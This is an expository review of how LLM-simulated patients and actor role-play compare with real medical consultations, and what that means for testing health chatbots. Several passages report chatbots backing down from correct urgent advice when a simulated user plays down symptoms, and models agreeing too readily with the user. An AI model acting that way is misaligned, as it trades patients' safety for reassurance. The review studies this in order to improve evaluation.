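The objection matters more for the finding about medical advice than for the one about simulation. People and GPT-4o worked from the same written scenarios, so the comparison between them was fair, and GPT-4o still failed to predict how people acted out those scenarios. Predicting how patients describe symptoms they actually have is probably harder.

The simulator's prompt came from earlier medical research and was standard at the time, but it contained nothing about forgetting a symptom, asking a narrow question or ignoring advice. It banned inventing symptoms, which was reasonable because the human participants had no additional symptoms to report. But the ban left the simulated patient little room to misdescribe symptoms, as people sometimes do. Every simulated participant had the same prompt, with no differences in age, education or trust in chatbots. The trial therefore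 shows that one simple simulator failed, which doesn't rule out a better one. Adding personas alone may not be enough to improve it, since they did not reliably improve the simulated customers in the tau-bench experiments.

### Do newer chatbots ask more questions?

All three advising models date from 2024 and are far weaker than today's. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models will probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but doubt whether people who use them will benefit. No one seems to have repeated the trial with 2026 models and members of the public, so the evidence on this is indirect.

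The closest thing to a follow-up is a Google study, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026). Through the Fitbit app, 13,917 people discussed their own symptoms with one of five Gemini chatbots, assigned at random. One let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do, and the other four asked for more information before giving their final list of possible diagnoses. The researchers compared the chatbots' lists with the diagnoses that some participants later reported getting from a clinician. Accuracy was on average 28% higher for the four that interviewed the user. Their top five suggestions included the reported diagnosis in 72% to 78% of cases.

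These results suggest that a chatbot can prevent much of the first loss in the Oxford trial by asking questions. They reveal nothing about the second, because Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list and not what the user concluded from it. The Oxford chatbots had also mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, and their users still did worse than the control group. (The two ranges aren't directly comparable, since one study used a list of plausible conditions and the other used a reported diagnosis.)

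By default, newer chatbots still tend to give advice too early. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) tested three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in July 2026 on four scripted patients. One patient opens with "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning" and only later mentions diabetes and a skipped insulin injection. In 9 of 12 conversations, the model's first reply included advice on home care before the patient had answered any questions. When the models were instructed to ask questions first, none of the 12 first replies included such advice.

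That instruction changed the order of the conversation more than its content. Even with it, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about long-term illness or medication in its first reply, compared with none without it. The study used only four cases and no human users, so it can't show how many people would have been harmed. But it does suggest that the missing questions depend partly on how developers set up a chatbot, not only on how capable the model is.

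Tests without people can also make a chatbot look worse than it is. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* used 60 written cases to test OpenAI's health product. According to Hua and colleagues, the chatbot recommended care that was not urgent enough in more than half of the emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) objects that the test made the chatbot answer with a single letter and barred it from asking questions. A patient at home can answer questions, so the failure rate in that test may be a poor estimate of the rate in actual use.

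### Better simulators, still without a human comparison

Developers have since built simulated patients that are harder to help. *ResidencyRL* (2026) describes one that checks each of its draft replies for eleven faults, including being too cooperative and knowing more than a patient plausibly would. *VeriSim* (2026) makes the patient communicate less clearly, which reduced the diagnostic accuracy of two medical models from 78–79% to about 63%. Real users would also be expected to lower accuracy. But the VeriSim researchers validated the simulator by having people rate its conversations, not by comparing its results with those of real users.

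Simulated patients can reveal faults in a chatbot even if they don't predict its failure rate. In *SIM-UT* (2026), simulated users played down their symptoms after triage chatbots had correctly recognised an emergency, such as reduced movement of a baby in the womb. The chatbots often backed down. A version built for Kenya initially kept to its urgent advice in only two of nine such scenarios, but did so in all nine after the developers changed its instructions and the software around the model.

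User feedback would probably have missed this fault, because someone who has just played down a symptom is likely to find reassurance helpful. The simulated users only had to show that the chatbot could fail in this way, since a developer can fix the fault without knowing how often it happens. Estimating how many real users would be wrongly sent home requires data on how often people play down their symptoms and what they do with the reply.

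Developers can use the Oxford data, instead of running a new human trial, to test whether newer simulators are any better at that task. Bean and colleagues have published the scenarios and conversations, with about 60 human responses for each combination of scenario and model. Llama 3 is openly available, so a developer could have a new simulated patient consult it about the same ten cases and compare the results with the human ones. The main risk is that the training data of a simulator trained after the release may include the human answers.

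## How role-played consultations differ from real ones

The people in the Oxford trial were acting as patients. Linguists were studying acted consultations long before language models were used to play patients. They mostly studied high-stakes medical exams in which doctors talk to actors, and found that the talk differed consistently from that in real consultations. A language model that plays a patient from an exam script may therefore closely match the actors but still differ from real patients.

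### Counting phrases and following turns

In *corpus linguistics*, researchers count words and phrases in a large collection of texts, or corpus, and compare the counts with those from another collection. In *conversation analysis*, they examine a short stretch of talk turn by turn, including pauses, nods and intonation, to work out what each speaker is doing. They can find unusually common phrases by counting, then use close reading to explain what people use them for.

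Atkins (2019), in *Assessing health professionals' communication through role-play*, used both methods. She compared 50 recordings (98,000 words) from the Clinical Skills Assessment, an exam for doctors qualifying as general practitioners (GPs) in the UK, with 37 real consultations (110,000 words) from London surgeries. Half of the exam recordings were passes and half were fails.

In the exam, seven of the ten most common phrases were variants of "tell me more about", which was rare in the real consultations. That count exaggerates the difference because the seven phrases are overlapping fragments, so saying "tell me a bit more about that" once adds to all of them. Counting cases is clearer, and in 28 of the 50 exam cases the candidate made some version of the request shortly after the patient's first statement.

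The two collections also differ in ways unrelated to acting. The London recordings came from a project on patients with limited English, which may have affected how the doctors phrased their questions. The phrase counts alone therefore can't show that role-play caused the difference, but the conversations' openings give a more specific reason to think it did.

### How the conversations open

In one exam case, an actor plays Ms Ainscombe, a patient worried about an inherited disease. A candidate whom Atkins calls Dr Huang, and who passed, greets her, gives his name and asks how he can help. The actor delivers her two scripted lines: her sister's baby has cystic fibrosis, and she wonders whether her own children will get it. Dr Huang says he is sorry to hear it and asks her to tell him a bit more. She adds that her sister found out three weeks ago and that the baby had been poorly, and ends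 with "quite a shock really". After a pause, he asks if he can ask a few more questions, and she answers them with little more than yes or no.

In one of the London surgeries, a doctor also asks how he can help. The patient explains that he got up after lying down last Sunday and was suddenly short of breath. Without being asked anything else, he describes how he panicked and nearly fainted, how the week went, and how he can feel the pulse in his neck as he speaks. The doctor says only "mhm", "right", "sure" and "yeah".

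Another GP says even less. She says "morning", finishes at her computer, turns to the patient and waits. The patient talks about dizziness, pressure at work and a manager who bullies her, and begins to cry. The GP silently passes her a box of tissues and doesn't speak again until nearly two minutes into the consultation. The patient does most of the talking for the first five and a half minutes, and she also talks about problems in her marriage.

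Actors playing patients gave first accounts that lasted 11.1 seconds on average. Atkins compares this with 27 seconds in an earlier study of real consultations by Heritage and Robinson, so the size of the gap is approximate. Still, the actor stops talking sooner than a real patient would, and the exam candidate has to say something. "Tell me more" is a reasonable response, even though the actor usually has little to add.

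A third candidate, Dr Malik, failed the Ainscombe case. This time the actor let her voice fall after the first scripted line and nodded four times, as if she expected a response. He only nodded back. When she had finished, he said "sure, sure" and asked whether she had found out recently. She answered briefly, and after some silence he asked her to tell him about herself. She replied, "what would you like to know", and he asked whether she worked, though he had just mentioned that she was a secretary. The examiners said he had failed to show sensitivity to her feelings.

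Atkins does not blame the result on one awkward opening. But the other candidates heard both lines in a single run, with an audible breath between them that signalled more to come, so two candidates can face slightly different patients even in the most tightly scripted part of the exam.

### Stock phrases and marks

Candidates who passed the exam used slightly more stock phrases than those who failed, although examiners who watched clips of it complained that some candidates sounded "formulaic". Hawthorne, Roberts and Atkins (2017), in *Sociolinguistic factors affecting performance in the Clinical Skills Assessment of the MRCGP*, counted these phrases in 40 cases from the same exam. Clear fails averaged 6.6 per case, borderline fails 8.5, borderline passes 8.0 and clear passes 9.2.

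Weaker candidates tended to drop the phrases in as isolated fragments and then change the subject, while stronger ones placed them where they suited the conversation and loosened the wording. *Assessing institutional empathy in medical settings* (Atkins and Roberts, 2018) quotes one of the stronger candidates as saying, "Do you know what – I really do understand that". Candidates thus had to show empathy in words that an examiner could mark, while hiding that they had learned the words for the exam.

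Sounding sincere in a role-played consultation may be harder for doctors who trained abroad. In Hawthorne and colleagues' study of 198 candidates, 26 of the 67 international graduates passed, compared with 43 of the 47 UK graduates from ethnic minorities and all 84 white UK graduates. Atkins and Roberts argue that under close scrutiny, small differences in rhythm and intonation can make a sincere remark sound rehearsed. The analysis doesn't show how much of the gap in pass rates this explains, because the groups may also have differed in clinical knowledge and familiarity with this kind of exam.

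### Who talks and who interrupts

In *The reality of role-play*, de la Croix and Skelton (2009) counted words and interruptions in 100 assessed conversations between actors and third-year medical students. The table compares their results with those from the GP exam and real consultations.

| | Student exams | GP exam | Real consultations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's or student's share of the talk | 45% | 68% | 61% |
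| Patient's or actor's share of the interruptions | 74% | 50% | 33% |

The shares of talk are only roughly comparable, because de la Croix and Skelton counted words and Atkins measured speaking time. The figures for talk and for interruptions in real consultations also come from different sets of recordings.

Third-year students talked less than real doctors do, probably because they know too little to lead a consultation, so the actor leads it for them. GP candidates talked more than real doctors do, probably because they are nearly qualified and have plenty to explain, and the actors give short answers. In both exams, the actors interrupted more than real patients do.

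Actors took charge in other ways too. In *The simulation game* (2013), de la Croix and Skelton report that the actors asked more direct questions than the students, raised more of the topics, were more likely to ignore a change of subject, and ended the consultation. In the GP exam, Hawthorne and colleagues found that actors pointed out misunderstandings 61 times and candidates 27 times.

### The actor, the illness and the examiner

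These differences arise partly because the actor already knows the diagnosis and what the candidate is supposed to cover, whereas a real patient usually comes to find out what is wrong. The script also sets how forthcoming the actor should be. *Simulated consultations* (Atkins, Roberts and colleagues, 2016) reproduces instructions for one actor to be reticent and for another not to keep information back. Developers now give similar instructions to language models that play patients. Actors also draw on their own reactions, so a candidate who irritates the actor may get a less helpful patient.

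Role-played consultations also differ because the actor is not ill and has no history of symptoms to recount beyond what is in the script. Pilnick, Trusson and colleagues (2018), in *Using conversation analysis to inform role play and simulated interaction*, describe a comparison of real and simulated appointments with surgeons. Real patients related their symptoms to earlier illnesses and to the events that led to their referral, while actors presented theirs as strange and new, as if they were seeing a GP for the first time.

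Calls to vets provide evidence about this cause without the influence of an exam. In *Can humans simulate talking like other humans?*, Stokoe, Sikveland and colleagues (2020) compared 63 calls from pet owners with 48 from mystery shoppers, who pose as customers to check a service. Owners mostly rang to book an appointment and often mentioned what was wrong with the animal. The shoppers never booked an appointment, and none expressed worry about a pet. They asked almost exclusively about prices and procedures, although their instructions didn't require this. The receptionists didn't know which calls were simulated, so they weren't performing for an examiner. Some of the difference may reflect the shoppers' assignment, since someone checking a service has no reason to book.

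Finally, an examiner is listening to the role-play, and police interviews show how this changes the way professionals talk. Stokoe (2013), in *The (in)authenticity of simulated talk*, compared the openings of real interviews with those of training interviews, in which actors played the suspects. Officers did much the same things in both, such as identifying everyone present, but more elaborately in training. In training interviews, but not in real ones, they asked suspects whether they could use their first names, as guidance on building rapport recommends. They also said "my name is" in training interviews and "I am" in real ones, and Atkins noticed the same contrast between her exam candidates and a London GP.

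Being overheard can't be the whole explanation, because the police also record real interviews, which a court may hear. But a trainee's listener is judging technique. An examiner can mark only what a candidate says or does, not whether the candidate feels compassion. Atkins and Roberts cite the writer Leslie Jamison, a former medical actor whose checklist included whether the student had "voiced empathy".

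### A repeatable exam may test the wrong skill

An exam that uses role-played consultations is reproducible if equally good candidates get similar marks no matter who plays the patient or does the marking. It is valid if the marks reflect the skill the exam is meant to measure. Atkins, Roberts and colleagues argue that research on these exams has focused on reproducibility and related statistics, and that a reproducible exam may be measuring how well doctors perform in role-play.

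For example, if the GP who passed the tissues waited silently in the exam, the actor would probably stop after about 11 seconds, and the examiner would have no expression of empathy to mark. Several examiners could agree on her low score without learning anything about how she treats distressed patients.

Doctors and actors tend to rate the encounters as realistic, as defenders of the exams point out, but people are poor at recalling the details of a conversation they have just had. Defenders also point out that doctors have failed to detect actors sent unannounced into their surgeries. Those doctors had no examiner in the room, so this is little evidence of how candidates behave in an exam.

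A stronger defence is that an artificial test can still rank doctors correctly, just as a crude simulated customer may still rank two chatbots correctly. Neither Atkins nor de la Croix and Skelton can rule this out, because they didn't follow the same doctors from the exam into practice. To settle this, researchers would have to compare exam marks with independent ratings of each doctor's real consultations.

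### What happens in real surgeries

*The ‘One in a Million’ study* (Jepson, Salisbury and colleagues, 2017) describes the best British evidence on ordinary consultations, an archive of 327 recordings of 23 GPs at 12 practices in the west of England. These and other recordings contain several things that exam scripts often leave out.

Trainers teach doctors to ask about a patient's ideas, concerns and expectations, and exam candidates do so. Edwards, Sellers and colleagues (2023), in *Ideas, concerns, expectations, and effects on life (ICEE) in GP consultations*, looked for these in 92 consultations from the archive. GPs asked about expectations in only 3, while patients or their companions volunteered them in 45.

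Real consultations often cover more than one problem. Patients in the archive discussed 1.58 problems per visit on average, and as many as five. According to *Safety netting in routine primary care consultations*, which covers 318 of the recordings, GPs assessed more than one problem in 47.5% of them. Edwards and colleagues, who included only visits with at least one new problem, counted an average of 2.1 problems per visit. Exams often exclude patients with several long-term conditions.

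Patients in real consultations don't raise all their concerns at the start. *The Role of Health Care Communication in Treatment Outcomes* reports that they come to a visit with about three concerns but often mention just one in reply to the usual opening question. *Concerns voiced by patients and GPs' responses during psychosocial visits* analyses Dutch consultations about psychological and social problems. In those recorded between 1995 and 2008, 58.5% of patients' hints and stated worries came while the doctor was discussing treatment, and only 11.5% came in their opening statements. This may be only because the treatment phase was longer, but a doctor who stopped listening after the opening would still have missed most of them. *Communication in Primary Healthcare* (2024), a review of conversation analysis, describes Danish patients who used pauses in the business of the visit to mention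 distress. A role-played exam has few such pauses because it is timed and the doctor has no computer to use.

**Companions.** A third person took part in 16% of the archive's consultations. *Investigating the Factors Behind Patients' Desire and Decision to be Accompanied* (2025) puts the figure for adults at a third to a half. The archive's figure is probably low because it excluded people who lacked the capacity to consent or didn't speak fluent English, and these people often need a companion. A child's companion may also help with clinical tasks, as a carer did in 12 of the 20 consultations in *Translating primary care to telehealth*.

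**Physical examination.** In *Translating in-person care to telehealth*, GPs felt the affected area and tested movement in 26 of 31 consultations about muscles, bones and joints. Examinations took up about 10% of consultation time. In a role-played exam, a candidate may start to examine the actor before the examiner interrupts with a card listing the findings. Even good candidates often stumble here because they have to switch from treating the actor as a patient to reading a result and back again.

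Every patient in the GP exam is new to the doctor. In real practice, a GP who expects to see a patient again can leave a question for next time. In Edwards and colleagues' sample, 29% of patients said they were seeing their usual GP. Of the 311 patients in the archive whose records the researchers could check, 227 consulted again within three months, 128 of them with the same doctor.

An exam case lasts ten minutes, while real consultations in the archive averaged 12 minutes and ranged from 79 seconds to nearly 38 minutes. Real GPs are also short of time, but they can overrun or ask the patient to come back. Exam candidates gathered little information after the first five minutes, and Hawthorne and colleagues found that those who gathered information later tended to score lower, even when they reached the right diagnosis. The lower score may be fair if the candidate forgot to ask something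 earlier, but a doctor who learns from it not to reopen the history will handle late disclosures badly.

### Role-play for teaching

Role-play can still be useful despite these differences. De la Croix and Skelton argue that a simulated consultation needs only enough realism for its educational purpose. An actor who keeps the conversation going for a nervous student isn't behaving like a real patient, but may be teaching the student well. Students can make mistakes without hurting anyone, stop and try again, and hear from the "patient" how a remark came across.

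Pilnick and colleagues reviewed studies of such training and found that nearly all reported benefits, although these were often gains in confidence or in marks from other simulations. One study compared the skills that trained staff used with real patients and with actors, and found no significant difference. In another, medical students said that real patients gave information more readily, without constant prompting, which fits Atkins's comparison of the openings.

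Stokoe (2014), in *The Conversation Analytic Role-play Method (CARM)*, proposes training without actors. A trainer plays a recording of a real encounter, pauses it at a critical moment and asks the trainees what they would say next. Trainees work with authentic talk, but Pilnick and colleagues object that they don't get to practise responding on the spot.

Pilnick and colleagues would rather keep the actors and train them from recordings. Analysts would first work out how a particular group of patients talks, such as when they ask questions and how they respond to a diagnosis, and actors would then learn those habits. The actor who plays Ms Ainscombe might learn to carry on with her story when the doctor says "mhm". The method is slow and fairly expensive, and it needs someone trained in conversation analysis. Suitable recordings exist, though, since nearly 90% of the patients in the One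 in a Million study agreed to let their recordings be used in training materials.

Analysis of real talk has already improved one kind of consultation. Neurologists can learn something about whether a seizure is epileptic from how a patient describes it, if the patient can describe it freely. Pilnick and colleagues discuss a one-day course that taught trainee neurologists to open with a neutral question and tolerate silence. Recordings made before and after the course showed that their real patients gave fuller and more useful accounts afterwards.

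More lifelike actors would help less in exams than in teaching. An actor who responds naturally to each candidate will tell some a long story and others a short one, which makes their marks harder to compare. Atkins, Roberts and colleagues point out that complete standardisation would require the actor to recite a script like a robot, so examiners have to choose how much realism to give up for fairness. A teacher can accept the variation and discuss it with the student afterwards.

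## How virtual patients compare with human ones

To test whether a virtual patient behaves like a real one, researchers need human conversations to compare it with. Privacy rules make recordings of real consultations hard to obtain, so most researchers use acted ones or ask clinicians how realistic the virtual patient seems. Atkins found that actors open consultations differently from real patients and volunteer less, so a virtual patient that matches an actor may still be unlike a real patient.

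### From a hospital record to a character

Kyung, Chung and colleagues (2025) build each virtual patient in *PatientSim* from two parts. One is a clinical profile of 24 items, including symptoms, level of pain, medical history and family history. They took these items from MIMIC, a public database of hospital records, and produced 170 profiles of emergency patients with a heart attack, pneumonia, a urinary tract infection, a blocked intestine or a stroke. They chose conditions that a doctor can tell apart by talking to the patient, because the simulator doesn't provide test results.

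The other part is a persona with four settings:

| Setting | Options |
|---|---|
| Personality | Neutral, impatient, overanxious, distrustful, overly positive, verbose |
| Language level | Basic, intermediate, advanced |
| Recall of medical history | High, low |
| Confusion | Normal, high |

The first three settings give 36 personas (6 × 3 × 2). The 37th is the highly confused patient, who has a neutral personality, intermediate language and good recall so that confusion doesn't get mixed up with the other traits. This patient is meant to start incoherently and become clearer during the conversation. A doctor has to ask a patient with low recall more questions to get a reliable history.

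The prompt combines the profile, the persona and some general rules of behaviour. Some simulators also have detailed rules on disclosure. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) labels every fact about a psychiatric patient with one of four levels. The level determines whether the patient volunteers the fact, mentions it once the topic comes up, gives it only in reply to a direct question, or holds it back at first because it is sensitive. Suppose a patient sleeps badly, drinks heavily and has thought about suicide. The model might mention the poor sleep in its first reply and the drinking when the doctor asks about alcohol, but hold back the suicidal thoughts until later.

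Other designs divide the work into steps. *Human or LLM as Standardized Patients?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) separates the choice of what to disclose from the wording of the reply. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026) prompts the model to find the relevant facts, reword them in the patient's style and then build them into a reply. The model outputs the original facts next to the reworded ones, so a person can check whether the meaning has changed.

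Building a virtual patient from a real patient's record makes the medical facts more plausible, but the record contains little about how the patient talked. It holds what a clinician learned, usually after asking questions, and thought worth writing down, so the virtual patient can't have a secret that the real doctor never discovered.

### What clinicians think of them

Four clinicians each talked to 27 PatientSim personas, played by Llama 3.3 70B, and gave them an average of 3.89 out of 4 across six criteria. On most of the criteria, the clinicians rated how well the patient matched a persona description they had read beforehand, though on another they rated whether the patient communicated as they would expect a real emergency patient to. The score is therefore mainly evidence that the model follows its instructions.

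The physician audit in *GPAGENTBENCH-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the same limitation. The benchmark tests medical models on 2,428 cases from GPs' records, with GPT-4o-mini as the patient. It uses PatientSim's settings with small changes, such as a patient who plays down symptoms to please the doctor. On average, the opening complaint covers 2.2 of a patient's 4.9 symptoms, and the doctor model has to find the rest. Two senior physicians read a random sample of complete conversations and rated their factual consistency, realism and faithfulness to the persona. Chen and colleagues report high ratings on all three and strong agreement between the physicians. But the physicians were comparing the virtual patients with their own expectations, since the benchmark has records of the original visits but no recordings.

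Clinicians were less impressed by the simulated psychiatric patients in *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026). Four of the six found the patients moderately realistic, one slightly and one very. The patients nevertheless appeared to follow their script well. None of the clinicians reported a factual inconsistency, and four described a guarded or flat manner that matched the script.

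Ratings of authenticity also depend on who gives them. In the Leeds experiment by Saggar and colleagues, patient volunteers agreed that the simulated patient was authentic in 10 of 12 ratings, while clinicians agreed in only 6 of 12. Each group had only three people, so one or two strict clinicians could account for the gap.

### Forty-four virtual patients in a guessing test

Another approach is to ask people to tell virtual patients from human ones. In *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues (2026) turned the patient's side of 44 transcripts of consultations about respiratory problems into scripts, and had GPT-4o play each patient. They gave the model the doctor's original lines one at a time. Fifty psychology undergraduates each read 20 extracts, half with a human patient and half with a virtual one, and guessed which was which.

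The two versions of this study differ on who the human patients were. The workshop version, by Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues (2025), describes the source as real doctor–patient dialogues. The abstract of the 2026 version also refers to real patients, but according to its methods section, resident doctors played the patients and senior medical students played the doctors, all in Canada. The undergraduates were therefore comparing GPT-4o with doctors pretending to be ill, who already knew which symptoms matter and how to describe them.

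Half of the undergraduates got a hint that computer-generated replies tend to be more formal and detailed, with fewer filler words and repetitions.

| | Human extracts judged human | Virtual extracts judged human | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | 78% | 68% | 55% |
| With the hint | 85% | 48% | 68% |

The gap between the first two columns is more informative than the figure Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues emphasise, which is an average accuracy of 42% on the virtual patients alone. That figure is below chance, but it is low largely because the undergraduates tended to answer "human". Those without the hint gave that answer for about 73% of all extracts, and someone who always gave it would score 0% on the virtual patients. Without the hint, the gap between the columns was only 10 points, so GPT-4o passed as human fairly well. With the hint, it grew to 36 points,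 so the extracts differed in ways a reader could learn to notice. A medical student who practised with virtual patients every week might learn to notice these differences without being told.

Experts also checked 21 of the virtual patients' transcripts and judged 96.6% of the replies accurate and appropriate. The most common error was an invented fact, which occurred in 2.8% of turns. Conversations averaged about 52 turns, so each contained one or two invented facts on average.

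The test couldn't show how a virtual patient changes the course of a consultation, because the doctor's lines were fixed. In one example, GPT-4o writes in its first reply that the cough began five years ago, but the doctor then asks when it started. Later, the doctor refers to a wheeze the patient has "mentioned". GPT-4o had not mentioned one, but it replies that it mostly notices the wheeze at night.

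### Length, vocabulary and emotion

Counting features of the conversations is more precise than asking people to guess. A later study, *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues, 2026), gave ten models the doctor's lines from 21 of the same Canadian consultations and compared their replies with the resident doctors'. *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) simulated patients with depression by combining seven models with two established ways of building a patient. It had each simulated patient talk to a model playing a therapist, then compared these conversations with crowd-sourced and acted ones. Neither study used recordings of real patients.

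| Measure | Human reference | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Words per turn, respiratory cases | 12.9 | 11.8 to 89.7 |
| Interjections per turn, respiratory cases | 1.12 | 0.48 to 0.96 |
| Neutral replies, respiratory cases | 69% | About 51% on average |
| Words per message, depression | 18 | 64 to 319 |
| Neutral replies at a given turn, depression | About 30 to 50% | Almost none after the first turn |

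Reply length varied a great deal between models. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the resident doctors, while Claude Haiku 4.5 used 36 words per turn. Some models rarely used interjections such as "oh" and "hmm", which is harder to see in counts per turn because their replies were longer. Haiku used about 25 interjections per 1,000 words, compared with 87 for the resident doctors, although its 0.89 per turn was close to their 1.12.

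The models also used a wider vocabulary. One measure of this is the average number of words a speaker says before repetition lowers the share of different words to a fixed level. In the study of 44 virtual patients, this number was about 40 for the resident doctors and about 56 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o tended to say more than the human when the human's answer was short and less when it was long, so its replies varied less in length.

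Models also kept closer to the wording of the question. Asked about a sore throat, GPT-4o replied, "No, I haven't had a sore throat." All ten models in the later comparison scored higher than the resident doctors on how closely each reply matched the meaning of the doctor's last line. Saggar and colleagues describe a similar habit in GPT-3.5. When the simulated doctor said it was good to hear that Jack had been doing well, the simulated father answered that it was a relief that Jack had been doing well.

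The two studies seem to point in opposite directions on emotion. In the respiratory cases, the models expressed more fear, disgust and sadness than the resident doctors. In the depression cases, the models' messages were mostly negative for the first few turns, then quickly became mostly positive, while the people in the reference conversations changed more slowly and less uniformly. At every point in the first 16 turns, over 40% of those people were still going over the same problem, whereas most simulated patients had begun to reflect on theirs or resolve it by about the third turn.

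In all of these studies, the virtual patients produced less neutral talk than the human ones. People who are ill, or acting ill, say many things without expressing any particular feeling, but models seem to express one in most turns. Longer replies give a model more room to do so, but length doesn't fully explain the difference. GPT-4o's replies were slightly shorter than the human ones, yet its share of neutral replies was further from the human share than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote more. The respiratory study used an automatic classifier to label emotions and didn't check the labels against human judgment, so some descriptions of phlegm may have been labelled as disgust.

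Some of the differences between simulated patients and actors may not be differences from real patients. The resident doctors were answering a long checklist of questions, which invites short replies. Real patients tend to speak for longer than actors at the start of a consultation, so a model that is wordier than an actor might be closer to a real patient at that point. This argument is harder to make for depression, where even the least wordy simulated patients wrote three and a half times as much as the people. The 20 mental health professionals who assessed Hoang and colleagues' simulations also thought that real patients struggle to put things into words early on, and that the less realistic simulations told too coherent a story.

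### Telling the doctor too much

*State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) identifies oversharing and a lack of variety as the two most common problems with virtual patients. When a patient overshares, the student or medical chatbot doesn't have to do the work of taking a history.

Newer models still overshare unless the design prevents it. Mohammadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Terra 30 psychiatric case histories and told it to play the patients. Two psychology experts interviewed these simulated patients and judged that they disclosed too much in 11 of the 30 interviews. With the structured profiles and the four disclosure levels, that number fell to 3. The number of interviews with artificial-sounding expression fell from 12 to 2, and the rating for overall authenticity rose from 3.47 to 4.50 out of 5. The structured profiles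 also added personality traits and details of the patient's life, so the disclosure levels may not account for all of the improvement.

The experts' first diagnosis matched the intended one in 29 of the 30 interviews with structured profiles, compared with 24 of 30 without them. Mohammadi and colleagues count this as an improvement, and it probably is one for testing a diagnostic system, but it isn't clear that the profiles make the patients more realistic. The model that wrote the profiles had access to the diagnosis, and may have made the patients fit textbook descriptions more closely than real patients do.

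*State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation* describes how Schlager and colleagues (2026) score each virtual patient on six personality traits, which determine how cooperative the patient is and what it withholds until the doctor asks repeated, targeted questions. It objects that willingness to talk should also depend on how the doctor behaves and whether the patient has come to trust them. One of the psychiatric intake interviews supports this. When a clinician remarked that the patient couldn't fight their way out of the numbness, the patient disclosed more than they had in response to the previous question.

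Efforts to stop virtual patients from oversharing may go too far. The script for the 44 virtual patients told GPT-4o to start with the main complaint and mention other symptoms only when asked or when they were relevant, which is close to how an actor behaves in an exam. Real patients often volunteer a great deal while telling a story, so a virtual patient that waits for questions may avoid oversharing but give students no practice in listening to such stories.

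### A comparison with real patients

The best evidence comes from *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence* (Matos, Buege and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 2,053 conversations between real patients and a health chatbot. It found that people varied widely in how they communicated and expressed emotion, whereas developers often test chatbots on simulated patients who are cooperative and articulate.

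They then built a simulator that separately handles the clinical facts, the patient's emotional state, the patient's conversational strategy, and the writing style. Fifteen people tried to tell its conversations from real ones and were right 55% of the time. Guessing would give 50% if half of the conversations were simulated. As in the undergraduates' test, a better-informed grader could spot features that an overall figure near 50% doesn't reflect, but this test at least compared the simulator with real patients.

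Separating facts from manner let Matos and colleagues run something like the perturbation tests that researchers use on LLM judges. They had four language models assess how urgently patients needed care, using five personas and 1,164 cases that clinicians had graded for urgency. They found that communication style could significantly change the models' assessments.

A patient's conversational style could make a chatbot work less well in two ways. The model may respond to the patient's tone, for example by rating a calm patient's symptoms as less serious. Or the patient may leave something out, such as an embarrassing symptom they won't mention until the chatbot asks about it tactfully. A developer would fix the first problem by changing how the model weighs what it reads, and the second by having it ask more questions. A developer who tests a chatbot on only one articulate persona could release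 it without noticing that it works less well for other people.

The result doesn't show how often real patients get the wrong advice because of their style. That depends on how many patients resemble each persona and whether those patients would have reacted to the chatbot's questions as the simulator did. Most of the researchers work for Verily Health, which has its own consumer health assistant. The original conversations were typed messages to a chatbot, so the simulator is better suited to testing chatbots than to teaching students, whose patients will mostly talk to them face to face.

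### Passing as human is not the same as predicting people

A grader reads a transcript and decides whether a person could have written it. But a single transcript can't show how often patients would behave that way, which a developer needs to know when testing a medical chatbot.

A simulated patient can pass a realism test perfectly and still make an unsafe chatbot look safe. Suppose 70 of every 100 patients with a dangerous headache say at once that it came on suddenly, and the other 30 mention it only when asked. A simulated patient that always says so at once behaves like the 70, so a grader would have no reason to call any of its conversations fake. But a chatbot that never asks how the headache started would learn of the sudden onset from every simulated patient and miss it in 30 of every 100 real ones.

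Conversely, a simulated patient that never says "um" may be easy to spot but could still predict a chatbot's failures well if it leaves out symptoms as often as people do and misreads advice in the same way. For that purpose, its missing fillers would matter only if the chatbot reacted to them.

A transcript also doesn't show what the patient does after the conversation. The Oxford trial compared the final choices of simulated participants with those of people and found a difference that a test of whether the conversations sounded human would have missed. Matos and colleagues' simulator may well predict behaviour better than earlier ones, because it draws on a wider range of real communication. To confirm this, researchers would have to compare what its patients do with what real patients do when they talk to the same chatbot.

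### Why distress is hard to play

Developers train assistants to be clear and cooperative, to avoid abuse, and not to encourage hopelessness or self-harm. This training makes a model less likely to produce the text needed to play a depressed, hostile or confused patient. Hoang and colleagues cite work by Liu and colleagues suggesting that safety training limits how well models imitate depressed speech. In a related explanation, Saggar and colleagues say their simulated patient changed its mind so easily because models that learn from human feedback tend to agree with the user, who in a simulated consultation is the doctor.

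These explanations are plausible, but the evidence is indirect because none of these experiments compared a model before and after safety training. Some results also count against a simple version of the idea. In *A Voice-Enabled Virtual Patient System for Interactive Training in Standardized Clinical Assessment* (2025), experienced clinicians scored the virtual patients' symptoms as somewhat more severe than the researchers had specified. Models playing patients with respiratory complaints expressed too much fear. PatientSim's high ratings suggest that a model can act impatient or distrustful when told to.

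Staying distressed may be harder for a model than opening with despair. After a few kind words from the therapist, it starts to reflect on its problems and propose coping strategies. The simulated therapist may contribute to this, since the people in the reference conversations were not talking to one. Hoang and colleagues got the same pattern with a different simulated therapist, though that was also a language model.

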